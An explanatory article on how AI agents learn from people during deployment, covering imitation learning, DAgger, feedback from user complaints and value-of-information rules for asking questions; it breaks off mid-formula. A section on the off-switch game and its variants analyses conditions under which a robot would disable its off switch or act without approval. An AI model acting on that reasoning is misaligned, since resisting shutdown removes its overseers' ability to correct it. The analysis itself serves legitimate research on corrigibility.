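# Learning from people during deployment: when agents should ask for help, and how this differs from scheduled retraining

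## What does it mean for an agent to learn from people while it works?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as a robot that moves about a building or a language model that uses a web browser and other software. Developers build the models inside agents by machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself using many examples instead of following hand-written rules. For most agents, this training ends before deployment. If an agent then meets something its examples did not cover, it has to rely on what it has already learned, and it will do no better the next time unless engineers change it. Some researchers have proposed that the agent instead detect the gap while it works, ask a person about it and store the answer.

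### Why a released model stays fixed

Most current models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train general-purpose models. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, including people's judgements of its outputs. Information from people about what is correct or wanted is called supervision. Its simplest form is a label, such as the word "dog" attached to a picture of a dog.

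Deployment is the period when the system does its real work. Using a model does not in itself change its weights, so a chatbot that has answered a million questions has the same weights as on its first day.

Developers have reasons not to keep training a model while it is deployed. When a neural network trains on something new, the training tends to change weights that its earlier skills depend on, and those skills get worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that continual training takes a great deal of computation and that there is no reliable way to undo a wrong update. Developers also have to test the model again for quality and safety after every update.

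Retraining from scratch on all the data, old and new, avoids the forgetting but is often impractical. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes models at the manufacturer Bosch that support machine maintenance and had to handle 25 product configurations over five years. Each new configuration required an update while the older ones stayed in production, and the machines generated too much data for the company to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Methods designed to learn from new data without forgetting the old reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, including ordinary further training.

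Developers still update a fixed model. They collect feedback from users, track the system's performance and release new versions, often by training the existing model a little further or by connecting it to a database of recent facts. Scheduled retraining is an update that engineers plan and run in this way, either at set intervals or when they see a need through monitoring. It is the usual answer to drift, a change over time in the data or in the right answers, which makes a fixed model less accurate.

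Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, regard this arrangement as a basic weakness of current AI. They say the field has "outsourced" learning to human experts, who collect and clean the data, choose the order and method of training, measure the results and start again when the world no longer matches what they prepared for. They argue that a bigger training set does not solve the problem, because real life keeps changing and always produces cases that nobody collected. They propose building the experts' job into the machine, as a controller that monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error and switches the different forms of learning on and off. They acknowledge that this is still a blueprint.

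They also write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing". That is right about the weights but too strong for an agent as a whole, because an agent can store notes, rules or examples outside its weights and read them later. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who work for a company that makes such a memory system, tested this kind of learning in *Learning on the Job*. Their agents attempted 97 customer-service tasks for a fictional bank, four times each. After a failure, one version of the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote itself a rule for next time, with no change to its weights. With the model Mistral Large, that version succeeded 2.6 times as often as the same agent without the memory. With Claude Sonnet 5, the success rate rose from about 25% to 40%. However, the customers were simulated, and the corrections were always right, which one can't expect in a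 workplace. The agents also didn't ask for the corrections, but received them automatically after each failed conversation.

### The hotel greeting robot

*AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022), the best-known account of an agent that does its own asking, gives the example of an imaginary robot that greets guests in a hotel lobby. When the robot sees John, whose face it has already learned, it greets him by name. When it sees a man it doesn't recognize, it welcomes him to the hotel and asks his name, and he says it is David. His answer provides the supervision the robot needs to learn his face without an engineer's help. It takes some pictures of him, labels them "David" and updates its recognition model. The next time he crosses the lobby, it greets him by name too.

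In a real lobby, though, the unfamiliar object might be a dog, or a courier who will never come back. Liu and colleagues therefore put several decisions between noticing an object and learning it.

The process starts with novelty detection, recognising an input unlike anything the system was trained on. The system usually does this by scoring how far the input lies from every known category. A familiar thing can also be novel because of where it appears, like a deer in a crowded city street.

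The agent must next decide whether a new thing matters, because most do not. A greeting robot can ignore unfamiliar furniture, and a self-driving car can ignore unfamiliar objects in the shops along the road.

If the new thing matters, the agent has to describe it in categories it already has, because the description determines the response. Someone with luggage is probably a guest, so the robot greets them and asks their name. Someone without luggage is probably there to deliver or repair something, so the robot does nothing. If it sees an animal, the robot messages a hotel employee, who can also supply the label. When no description fits, the agent chooses a low-risk response, such as staying quiet for the robot or slowing down or stopping for the car.

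Each of these choices involves risk. A robot that mistakes a regular guest for a stranger may get the hotel a bad review, while a similar error by a car can kill someone. The agent should also update its estimate of risk with experience. A car that has safely crossed many shiny black surfaces and then slips on one has reason to slow down at the next.

The agent then asks a person. In another of the paper's examples, a car finds a black patch on the road and asks the passenger what it is, and the passenger says it is tar. If the car has no information about tar, it asks what to do, follows the instruction and saves it for future use.

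In the last step, the agent learns from the answer through an incremental update, a small change to the deployed model based on one or a few new examples, without retraining it from scratch. This can cause catastrophic forgetting. If the robot's recognition model is an ordinary neural network, adjusting it to recognize David's face may make it worse at recognizing John's.

Liu and colleagues contrast this with systems that are retrained offline "on the initiation of human engineers". Such a robot might well flag David as unknown, but it would keep greeting him as a stranger until a team had gathered pictures, labelled them, trained a new version and installed it. An earlier paper by Liu (2020), also titled *Learning on the Job*, compares learning during deployment to how people keep learning at work after their formal training.

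Two of the claims made for the framework are overstated. The claim that the process involves no engineers holds for each individual update, but somebody still has to decide how unfamiliar a face must be before the robot speaks up, and which responses it can choose from. The claim that training data gathered this way is free may be true for the developer, but gathering it takes a moment of David's time, and the group's own chatbot limits its questions to avoid annoying people.

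### What researchers have built

That chatbot, called CML (Command Matching and Learning), turns typed commands into actions such as switching on a lamp. For each action, the developer writes a few sample commands with a blank in them, for example "switch off the light in" followed by a place. If a user types "turn off the light in the kitchen" and CML finds no match, it offers a short list of the closest known commands and lets the user pick. It then adds the new wording to its samples, with the blank in place of "kitchen", so that the phrase will work for any user and any room. If it has no good guesses, it asks the user to rephrase, since a list of irrelevant options would make people lose confidence in it. CML handles only simple commands, and it assumes that everything a user types is relevant instead of trying to judge relevance.

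Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, built a version for pictures, closer to what the greeting robot would need. A neural network that never changes turns each picture into a list of numbers, $z$. For each category $i$ the program stores the average of these lists, $\mu_i$. When a picture lies far from every category it has learned well, the program asks for a label and moves the average for that category:

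$$\mu_i \leftarrow \frac{n_i\mu_i + z}{n_i + 1}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of pictures of that category so far. The tenth picture of David moves David's average a tenth of the way toward the new picture and leaves John's average unchanged. Because each update changes only one category's average, it causes no catastrophic forgetting.

In a test with 100 kinds of object, half of them introduced only after its simulated deployment, the program ended with 85.3% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for a network trained on all the kinds together. That is a small loss for an update that takes less than 15 milliseconds. But the program treated a category as new until it had 30 labelled examples, which would require a lot of questions if each picture needed its own answer. The test also took its labels from the dataset instead of asking anyone, so every answer was immediate and as accurate as the dataset.

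CML keeps what it learns as readable text, and most language-model agents that learn on the job do something similar. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), developers deploy most of these agents with frozen weights because continual weight updates are costly and complex. People can read, correct or delete a written note, but the agent has to retrieve it at the right moment. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that a growing store fills with stale and conflicting entries, until the agent may no longer retrieve a useful one. A lesson in the weights doesn't have to be retrieved and may carry over to new situations, but it is very hard to find or remove. Notes can carry over too, though this doesn't always help. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule that an agent learned from one kind of program repair can later enter its instructions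 for quite different ones.

### Four exchanges that look alike

Agents put questions to people for several reasons, and not all of them involve learning. The table separates four exchanges that are easily confused.

| Exchange | Who starts it | What the person gives | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking permission | The agent, before an action it is already able to take | Approval or refusal | Normally nothing |
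| Asking for help with one task | The agent, when it is stuck | A missing fact, an instruction or a takeover | Nothing once the task is done |
| Asking in order to learn | The agent, when its work turns up something new | A label, an instruction or an explanation | A change to the weights or to stored memory |
| Active learning | Engineers, who provide a dataset and start the process; an algorithm picks the items | Labels for those items | A change to the weights, usually before deployment |

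In the hotel, the robot asks permission when it checks with the receptionist before unlocking the luggage room for David. It can open the door but lacks the authority to do so. It asks for help with one task when it cannot make out what David is saying and calls the receptionist over. David gets his answer, but the robot will fail to understand the same sentence tomorrow. If it had stored the sentence with the receptionist's explanation, it would have been asking in order to learn. The robot could word its request the same way in both cases, but it learns only if the system saves the answer in a form that changes what it does later.

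People confuse active learning with learning during deployment because in both, a machine chooses what to ask. In active learning, it chooses from an existing collection. Engineers might have ten thousand photographs of the lobby and money to label five hundred, so the algorithm picks the five hundred that would improve the model most. Hired annotators usually label them. The greeting robot has no such collection, so it learns from the people who come through the door and gets its answers from whoever happens to be there.

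A request for help usually means any question or call for assistance that the agent starts. A correction or takeover that a person starts is an intervention. Liu and colleagues contrast their framework, in which the system takes the initiative, with robots that learn the names of objects from a human teacher who decides what to teach and when. However, an agent that is relied on to ask for help may not detect its own mistakes. If a robot mistakes David for John, it detects nothing new and does not ask, so it will keep calling him John until somebody corrects it.

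## What does help on the job teach that a prepared dataset does not?

Somebody who hears the greeting robot call David "John" can say "that's David", press a button that means "wrong", or greet David themselves while the robot records what they do. These kinds of help differ in how much the robot learns and how much work the person has to do.

### The kinds of help

| Kind of help | What the agent learns from it | What it costs the person |
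|---|---|---|
| Label | The right answer for one input | A moment, if they know the answer |
| Demonstration | One complete way to do the task | The skill to do the task, and the time to do all of it |
| Takeover | That things were going wrong, and a way out of that situation | Constant watching, and the skill to rescue a task halfway through |
| Rating | How good an attempt was, but not how to improve it | Very little, and they needn't be able to do the task |
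| Comparison | Which of two attempts was better | Very little each time, but the agent needs many |
| Spoken or written correction | What was wrong, and sometimes a rule for later cases | A sentence |
| Physical reset | Nothing about the right action, but it can try again | A trip to the robot after each attempt, to put things back |

The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) separates corrective feedback, about how to do the task better, from evaluative feedback, such as ratings and comparisons, about how well the agent did it. Evaluative feedback takes less effort from the person, but an agent that gets nothing else has to find better behaviour by trial and error, which takes more attempts, some of them dangerous. For that reason, according to the survey, comparisons mainly suit simulated environments. In the robot trials of *Correct Me if I am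 Wrong* (2021), ratings alone worked badly and takeovers worked better. Success in those trials depended on the quality of each teacher's corrections rather than the number.

A person can also give a relative correction, such as "slower" or "further left". They need to know which change would help, but not the right speed, as *Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals* (2024) explains. According to *Interactive Imitation Learning in State-Space* (2020), this is easier for non-experts than naming the exact action, and scores become ambiguous when all the attempts are poor. With a robot arm, the person can push it onto a better path. Methods that learn from such pushes assume that the new path serves the person's aims better, as *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) points out.

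Spoken or written feedback can apply to more than the case at hand. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a household robot that is new to its owners' home. An owner can correct a single action by telling the robot to clean a table with a different cleaner, or give it a rule for tables it hasn't seen yet by telling it that wooden surfaces always need a special cleaner.

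When people can speak up at any time, their silence may mean approval, as Metz and colleagues note. Some robot systems treat every moment without a correction as acceptable behaviour, although silence may also mean that nobody was watching.

Watching an agent takes a lot of time. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, studied how people can guide reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Their experiments used programs in place of people, because the work would have been enormous for a real person and would have slowed the training too much.

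Developers can collect nearly all these kinds of help before deployment by paying people to label pictures, perform tasks or rate attempts. The main argument for collecting help while the agent works is about which situations the help covers.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

In imitation learning, a program learns to copy a mentor, the person or system that shows it what to do. In the simplest version, which is offline, engineers record the mentor doing the task, and the program learns to predict the mentor's action in each recorded situation. But a good mentor rarely gets into difficulty, so recordings of a careful driver contain few views from halfway off the road. If the program steers slightly wrong, it ends up in a situation its training did not cover, and it is then more likely to steer wrong again.

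*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives two examples, both from computer games, of a learner failing in situations that its mentor's demonstrations did not cover. In a kart-racing game, a person steered round a track that floats in space, and the program learned to steer from the picture on the screen. Adding more of the person's laps did not reduce the program's falls, because the laps were all so similar. In a Mario game, the mentor was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The learner often ended up right against an obstacle, where the mentor had never been, and stayed stuck.

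Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), adds the situations the program itself reaches to the dataset. The mentor does the task once and the program trains on the recording. Then the program does the task itself, and for every situation it reaches, the mentor gives the action they would have taken. The program trains again on these answers and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. In the kart game, each round used one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

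The difference also shows up in the worst case. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\varepsilon$ be the average chance per step that the program picks a different action from the mentor, measured in the mentor's situations. The chance that it departs from the mentor at some point in the run is then at most $\varepsilon T$. After that it may be lost, and each of the remaining steps, up to $T$ of them, may cost 1. Multiplying the two gives

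$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ is the program's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and $\pi^*$ is the mentor's.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can reach 100, the maximum for a run of 100 steps. This happens if the program copies the mentor perfectly on every step except the first, always gets that one wrong, and never recovers, so that a 1% error rate loses the entire run. If the program instead has a 1% chance of error on each step, and still never recovers, it loses about 37 steps on average.

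For DAgger, Ross and colleagues measure $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the program itself reaches. They then imagine handing the run over to the mentor one step earlier each time, starting from the end. Each change affects the total cost by at most $u$ times the chance that program and mentor disagree at that step. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the mentor acts from then on. Adding up the $T$ steps gives

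$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,\varepsilon T + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is an amount that does not grow with $T$. If $u = 1$, the main term is now 1 instead of 100.

This comparison assumes that the mentor can recover quickly from the program's mistakes. A kart that drifts towards the edge can steer back, so $u$ is small. If one wrong action ruins everything after it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound grows with $T^2$ again. The mentor must also say what it would do in every situation the program reaches, over a number of rounds that grows roughly with $uT$. The proof also needs a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) training loss, which neural networks generally lack.

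The two values of $\varepsilon$ also apply to different situations. The program may easily reach a 1% error rate in the mentor's tidy situations, but its own situations include half-finished recoveries, which are harder to learn. The figures of 100 and 1 are comparable only if the program can reach 1% in both.

The most serious obstacle in practice is how much work the mentor must do. In early work with DAgger, the mentor was usually another program, because labelling every step is too much work for a person, at least in robotics, as *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* explains. Later versions require less of the mentor. In HG-DAgger, the person watches and takes over when they think it's necessary, and the robot trains only on what the person did. It therefore learns to recover from mistakes but not to avoid them. A successor, Intervention Weighted Regression,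 also trains on the robot's own actions and draws equally from both sets, which gives extra weight to the rarer takeovers. In LazyDAgger, a learned component of the agent decides when to call the mentor, so the agent asks for help instead of waiting for the person to step in.

### Can a program get the same benefit from recordings?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, imitation from recordings need not do badly on long tasks. For years, researchers had taken the $T^2$ bound as evidence that it must. The paper analyses offline imitation with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a program for giving a low probability to what the mentor did. Developers already use this loss widely, including to train language models.

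The proof looks at whole runs instead of single steps. Until the program first departs from the mentor, the two are in exactly the same situations. The chance that a run contains any departure is therefore the same whether one follows the mentor's path or the program's. With $n$ recorded runs, this chance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and it does not grow with the length of the task. Since a departure can cost at most $T$, the extra cost is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

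$$8T \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. If 1% of runs contain a departure, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 1, the same as DAgger's main term. The older bound remains correct, since a program that errs on 1% of *steps* can still lose everything. But under these conditions, training on complete runs with the right loss does not produce such a program.

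The conditions are strict:

- One of the available policies must match the mentor's exactly.
- The program must use the same weights throughout the task, as most neural networks do. If it has to learn a separate rule for every step, the quadratic growth returns and DAgger keeps its advantage.
- The mentor must always do the same thing in the same situation. With a mentor who varies, the number of runs needed can grow with $T^2$, though in the worst case this is equally true of interactive methods.

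Foster and colleagues tested the result on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and task length had little effect on how well the learner did. The mentor in those tests was a neural network with the same design as the learner, so an exact match was possible. On a third task, closing brackets in the right order, errors rose with length because longer sequences required a more complex mentor.

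A human mentor is unlikely to meet the first condition. The kart program applied a simple linear formula to a 25-by-19-pixel picture and could hardly reproduce a person's steering exactly. Its failures therefore don't contradict the theorem. Foster and colleagues show that when the match is imperfect, the remaining disagreement can again reduce performance by an amount that grows with $T^2$, at least with the simplest training loss.

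Foster and colleagues also give examples where interaction helps for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. In one two-step task, the mentor's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but any mistake there is easy to repair at the second step. A program with only recordings has to learn the complicated pattern, whereas DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn the repair. In another example, the program deliberately goes somewhere the mentor never goes, because the mentor's answer there reveals which of two policies the mentor follows. DAgger does not seek out such places, so it gains nothing from them. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived, but they expect interaction to help in practice, depending on the problem.

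All of these results assume that the task stays the same between training and use, which is often untrue for a deployed agent. The greeting robot could not have learned David's face from any number of recordings of earlier guests, and data from other homes can't teach a household robot where its new owners keep their plates. For agents like these, the need for such missing information is a stronger reason to learn on the job than the difference between $T$ and $T^2$.

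### How a complaint becomes a training signal

A mentor in DAgger supplies the right action in a form that the program can copy, whereas people who use a chatbot mostly just say what they didn't like. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train directly on such remarks. In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only."

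A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. After the complaint, the method computes the probabilities of the model's original answer a second time, with the complaint added to the prompt. For each token $y_i$ it then compares the two values:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns, $x$ is the conversation up to the answer, $o$ is the user's next message, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before the token. A positive value means the token looks better given the complaint, and a negative value means it looks worse.

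Suppose the model first gives "YES" a probability of 0.50, then 0.55 after reading the complaint, which is a log-ratio of about +0.1. The comma after "YES" drops from 0.60 to 0.03, a log-ratio of about −3, because the complaint makes the answer likely to end there. Training then makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely when the complaint is not in the prompt, so the model learns to stop after one word before anyone objects.

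The log-ratio shows where the answer went wrong, whereas a low rating would have shown only that something was wrong. The user doesn't have to write a better answer or do anything else extra. When the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, such as asking for 27 times 4 after getting a draft email, the values stay close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from it.

The signal depends on how well the model infers what the user's complaint implies. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the log-ratio for a whole answer equals the user's unspoken satisfaction with it, minus a normalising term. Real users can also encourage misleading or harmful answers, and the method cannot by itself distinguish good influence from bad.

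Engineers could also use this signal in scheduled retraining. The model can update after each message, but Kleine Buening and colleagues' largest test used 14,000 stored conversations that people had held with older models. The complaints in that test were therefore about another model's mistakes. DAgger's advantage is that the training covers the learner's own errors, so it applies only when a model learns from its own conversations.

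### The case for learning from experience instead

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents should learn mostly from the world and little from people. They object to what they call human prejudgement, where a person decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its consequences, because an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that its judges undervalue. They would instead reward agents for measured results, such as a patient's resting heart rate, a student's exam marks or the strength of a new material. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

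Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, on this idea, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent's picture of it will always need updating. This "big world hypothesis" is an argument against fixed models. It supports learning from people during deployment as much as learning from experience, so the disagreement is about which of the two agents should learn from.

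Their objection does apply to DAgger. Both of its bounds are relative to the mentor's performance, so they guarantee at most a program nearly as good as the mentor. Trial and error has no such limit, and it works well where a computer can easily check results and failures do no harm, as with proofs.

An agent that learns only from its own failures has to cause harm before it can learn to avoid it. In a small example from Abel and colleagues, an agent moves through a grid with lava pits, earning 1 point for reaching the goal and losing 200 for falling into lava. A person can block the fatal move and still send the agent the penalty, so the agent learns to avoid the lava without touching it. The passenger who told the car about the tar did something similar with one word. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a personal blog post replying to Silver and Sutton, makes the related objection that their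 account leaves out learning from others through language.

Experience also reveals little about what people want unless they show it. A household robot can find out by trial which cleaner removes a stain, but cleaning won't teach it that its owner likes the yellow tablecloth in summer. Silver and Sutton allow for this by letting a user set a goal such as "improve my fitness". The system picks measurements to match and adjusts its choice based on how satisfied the user reports being. They also welcome people's reports about consequences, such as whether a cake tasted good. Those reports are a form of help too, though they come after the event.

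People don't always complain when the robot does something they didn't want. Suppose it tidies away the letters on the kitchen table. A week later the owner can't find one and assumes they lost it themselves. The robot sees a clean table and hears no complaint, so it will tidy the letters away again unless it asks.

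## When is a question worth its cost?

The robot that tidies away letters could ask its owner about them, but an owner who had to answer questions about every object in the house would soon stop using it. Whether to ask depends on how much an answer would improve the robot's choice and how much trouble the question would cause. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to compare the two.

### What an answer is worth

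Suppose the robot finds letters on the kitchen table and estimates a 90% chance that its owner wants them put away. Putting them away is worth 10 points if the owner wants it and costs 20 if the owner doesn't. Leaving them there is worth 0. Without asking, the robot does best to put them away, with an expected result of

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$$

If the robot asked and got a correct answer, it would put the letters away only if the owner wanted that. The expected result would be $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$, which is 2 points higher than without asking. If interrupting the owner subtracts 3 points, the robot should tidy up without asking.

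In general,

$$\text{value of asking} = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] - c$$

where $y$ is the person's answer, $a$ is an action, $U(a)$ is how good its result is, and $c$ is the cost of the question. To get the first term, the agent finds the best action for each possible answer and averages the results, weighting each answer by its probability. The second term is the expected result of the best action without an answer.

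An agent that stores what it learns has more reason to ask. If one answer settles what to do with the letters on five evenings, it is worth 10 points instead of 2, so asking is worthwhile even if it loses the agent 3 points.

That figure assumes the robot would not otherwise find out. Suppose the owner would complain the first time the robot wrongly moved a letter. A robot that never asked would make the mistake at most once, losing 20 points with a probability of 0.1, or 2 points on average. Asking would save only those 2 points, however many evenings followed, which is less than the 3 points lost by asking. Asking is most valuable for mistakes that nobody reports, such as when the owner blames themselves for a lost letter.

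*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates a classic proof that, apart from the burden of asking, an answer never makes the expected result worse, provided the agent's probabilities are right and it can still take the same actions. This is because the agent can always ignore the answer. But an answer that would not change the agent's action has no value, even if it removes a lot of uncertainty. For example, if bank letters and electricity bills go in the same drawer, a robot putting them away gains nothing by asking which is which.

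Many systems choose questions by how much uncertainty each would remove. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared this approach with their own method, REVOIR, which estimates how much each question would improve the final result. In the test, a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, had to work out what users meant by ambiguous factual questions. REVOIR's best correctness score was 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 clarifying questions. The uncertainty-based version asked up to 9 and stayed below 0.54. The scores are nearly the same, so REVOIR's main benefit was fewer interruptions.

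In a second version of the test, users could correct wrong answers. REVOIR needed only two to four questions and corrections in total, with about the same correctness, because it could often answer first and let the user object. The other methods did not ask fewer questions. However, a language model played the users, and real users may leave after a wrong answer instead of correcting it.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to four tasks with very different stakes. For example, guessing an animal correctly was worth 1 point, and diagnosing a disease correctly was worth 10. The usual alternative is a confidence threshold, where the agent asks questions until it is, say, 90% sure. Developers have to adjust the threshold for each task because it doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be. The value calculation matched or beat the best adjusted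 alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The rule did worse when questions were expensive. In a series of guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, it led by 1.36 points at a cost of 0.05 per question. At a cost of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The rule can't do worse on average than asking nothing if the agent estimates its own uncertainty accurately, so the model was probably overestimating what its questions would achieve.

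Both methods also count only a question's benefit to the current task, so they would undervalue questions for an agent that keeps the answers and reuses them.

### Why uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer

The same calculation can give a machine a reason to let people stop it. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine are both rewarded for achieving what the person wants, but the machine doesn't know exactly what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case in which a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person, where $U$ may be negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch it off.

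A rational person allows the action only when it is good for them. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is therefore

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

$\Delta$ is the value of asking when the question is free. For the letters it is again $9 - 7 = 2$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative when the person is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even a robot 99% sure about the letters gains 0.2 points by waiting.

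The reason to defer depends on several conditions, and it can vanish when one of them fails.

**The robot becomes certain.** If the robot is sure that the action is good, $\Delta$ is zero, and any chance that the person will wrongly refuse makes waiting worse than acting. An agent that learns from people can reach this point because each answer removes some of the uncertainty that made asking worthwhile. If it has confidently learned something false, it has no reason to let anyone correct it.

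Deferring is not worthwhile when the person makes too many mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. In the letters example, suppose the owner gives the right verdict 80% of the time. Waiting then yields $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 20 = 6.8$, less than the 7 from acting at once. Waiting is worse because a robot that defers has to accept the verdict, whereas it would lose nothing by asking if it could ignore the reply. At 90% accuracy, waiting yields 7.9, so it is worthwhile again.

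For a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the paper puts this trade-off into one formula:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the person allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'$ is how fast that chance rises as $U$ increases. $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's ability to tell good actions from bad. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, when the person has limited rationality, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch.

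Consulting the person carries a large penalty, but the original game assumes that waiting carries none. If waiting lost the robot 3 points, the robot with the letters would do better to act. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (CIRL is a form of assistance game) shows that small changes to this assumption, or to the assumptions that the person is rational and that the game has only one round, can produce robots that avoid being switched off.

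Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot can learn what the person wants in some other way, it might disable the off switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

**The robot knows something the person doesn't.** *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

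| Computer runs | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which averages 1 point. The pair averages 1.75 points if the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking and waits for approval only when it has the other code. So even a helpful assistant with a rational user can do better by sometimes not deferring.

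This difficulty disappears if the assistant can tell the user what it knows. If it asks "This code is for version 1.0, shall I run it?", the user can make the right choice every time, which gives an average of 2 points. An agent's question is therefore worth more when it includes the facts the person needs to answer it.

Competition could also make waiting a disadvantage. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents still have a reason to defer when several of them interact. If two rivals each expect the other to act without approval, the one that waits may fall behind.

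In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to help, so designers can't solve these problems by making a robot as unsure as possible.

### Searching, working or asking

Besides guessing or asking, a working agent can often look for the answer itself, in old emails or a company's records, and it can do other work while it waits for a reply. One person may also be answering questions from several agents at once.

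*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models this situation. Each agent has a task that lacks one piece of information. In the paper's running example, agents handle purchases for a manager, and one doesn't know the longest delivery time the manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search the records once or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing fact. It can also submit a question, which stays open until the manager answers it or the agent finds the answer and withdraws it. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers each have a cost.

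Let $p$ be the probability that the fact is in the records at all, and $\alpha$ the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

The numerator is the probability that the records contain the fact and the agent misses it $k$ times, then finds it on the next search. The denominator is the probability that the first $k$ searches all fail, either because the fact isn't there or because the agent missed it each time. With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the chance that the next search succeeds falls from 0.30 at the start to 0.21 after one failure and 0.14 after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the fact.

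An agent with no other work left needs two thresholds, both of which count failed searches. One tells it when to submit its question. The other tells it when to stop searching while the question is open and the manager is away. For the second, another search is worthwhile if

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{h}\right) > s$$

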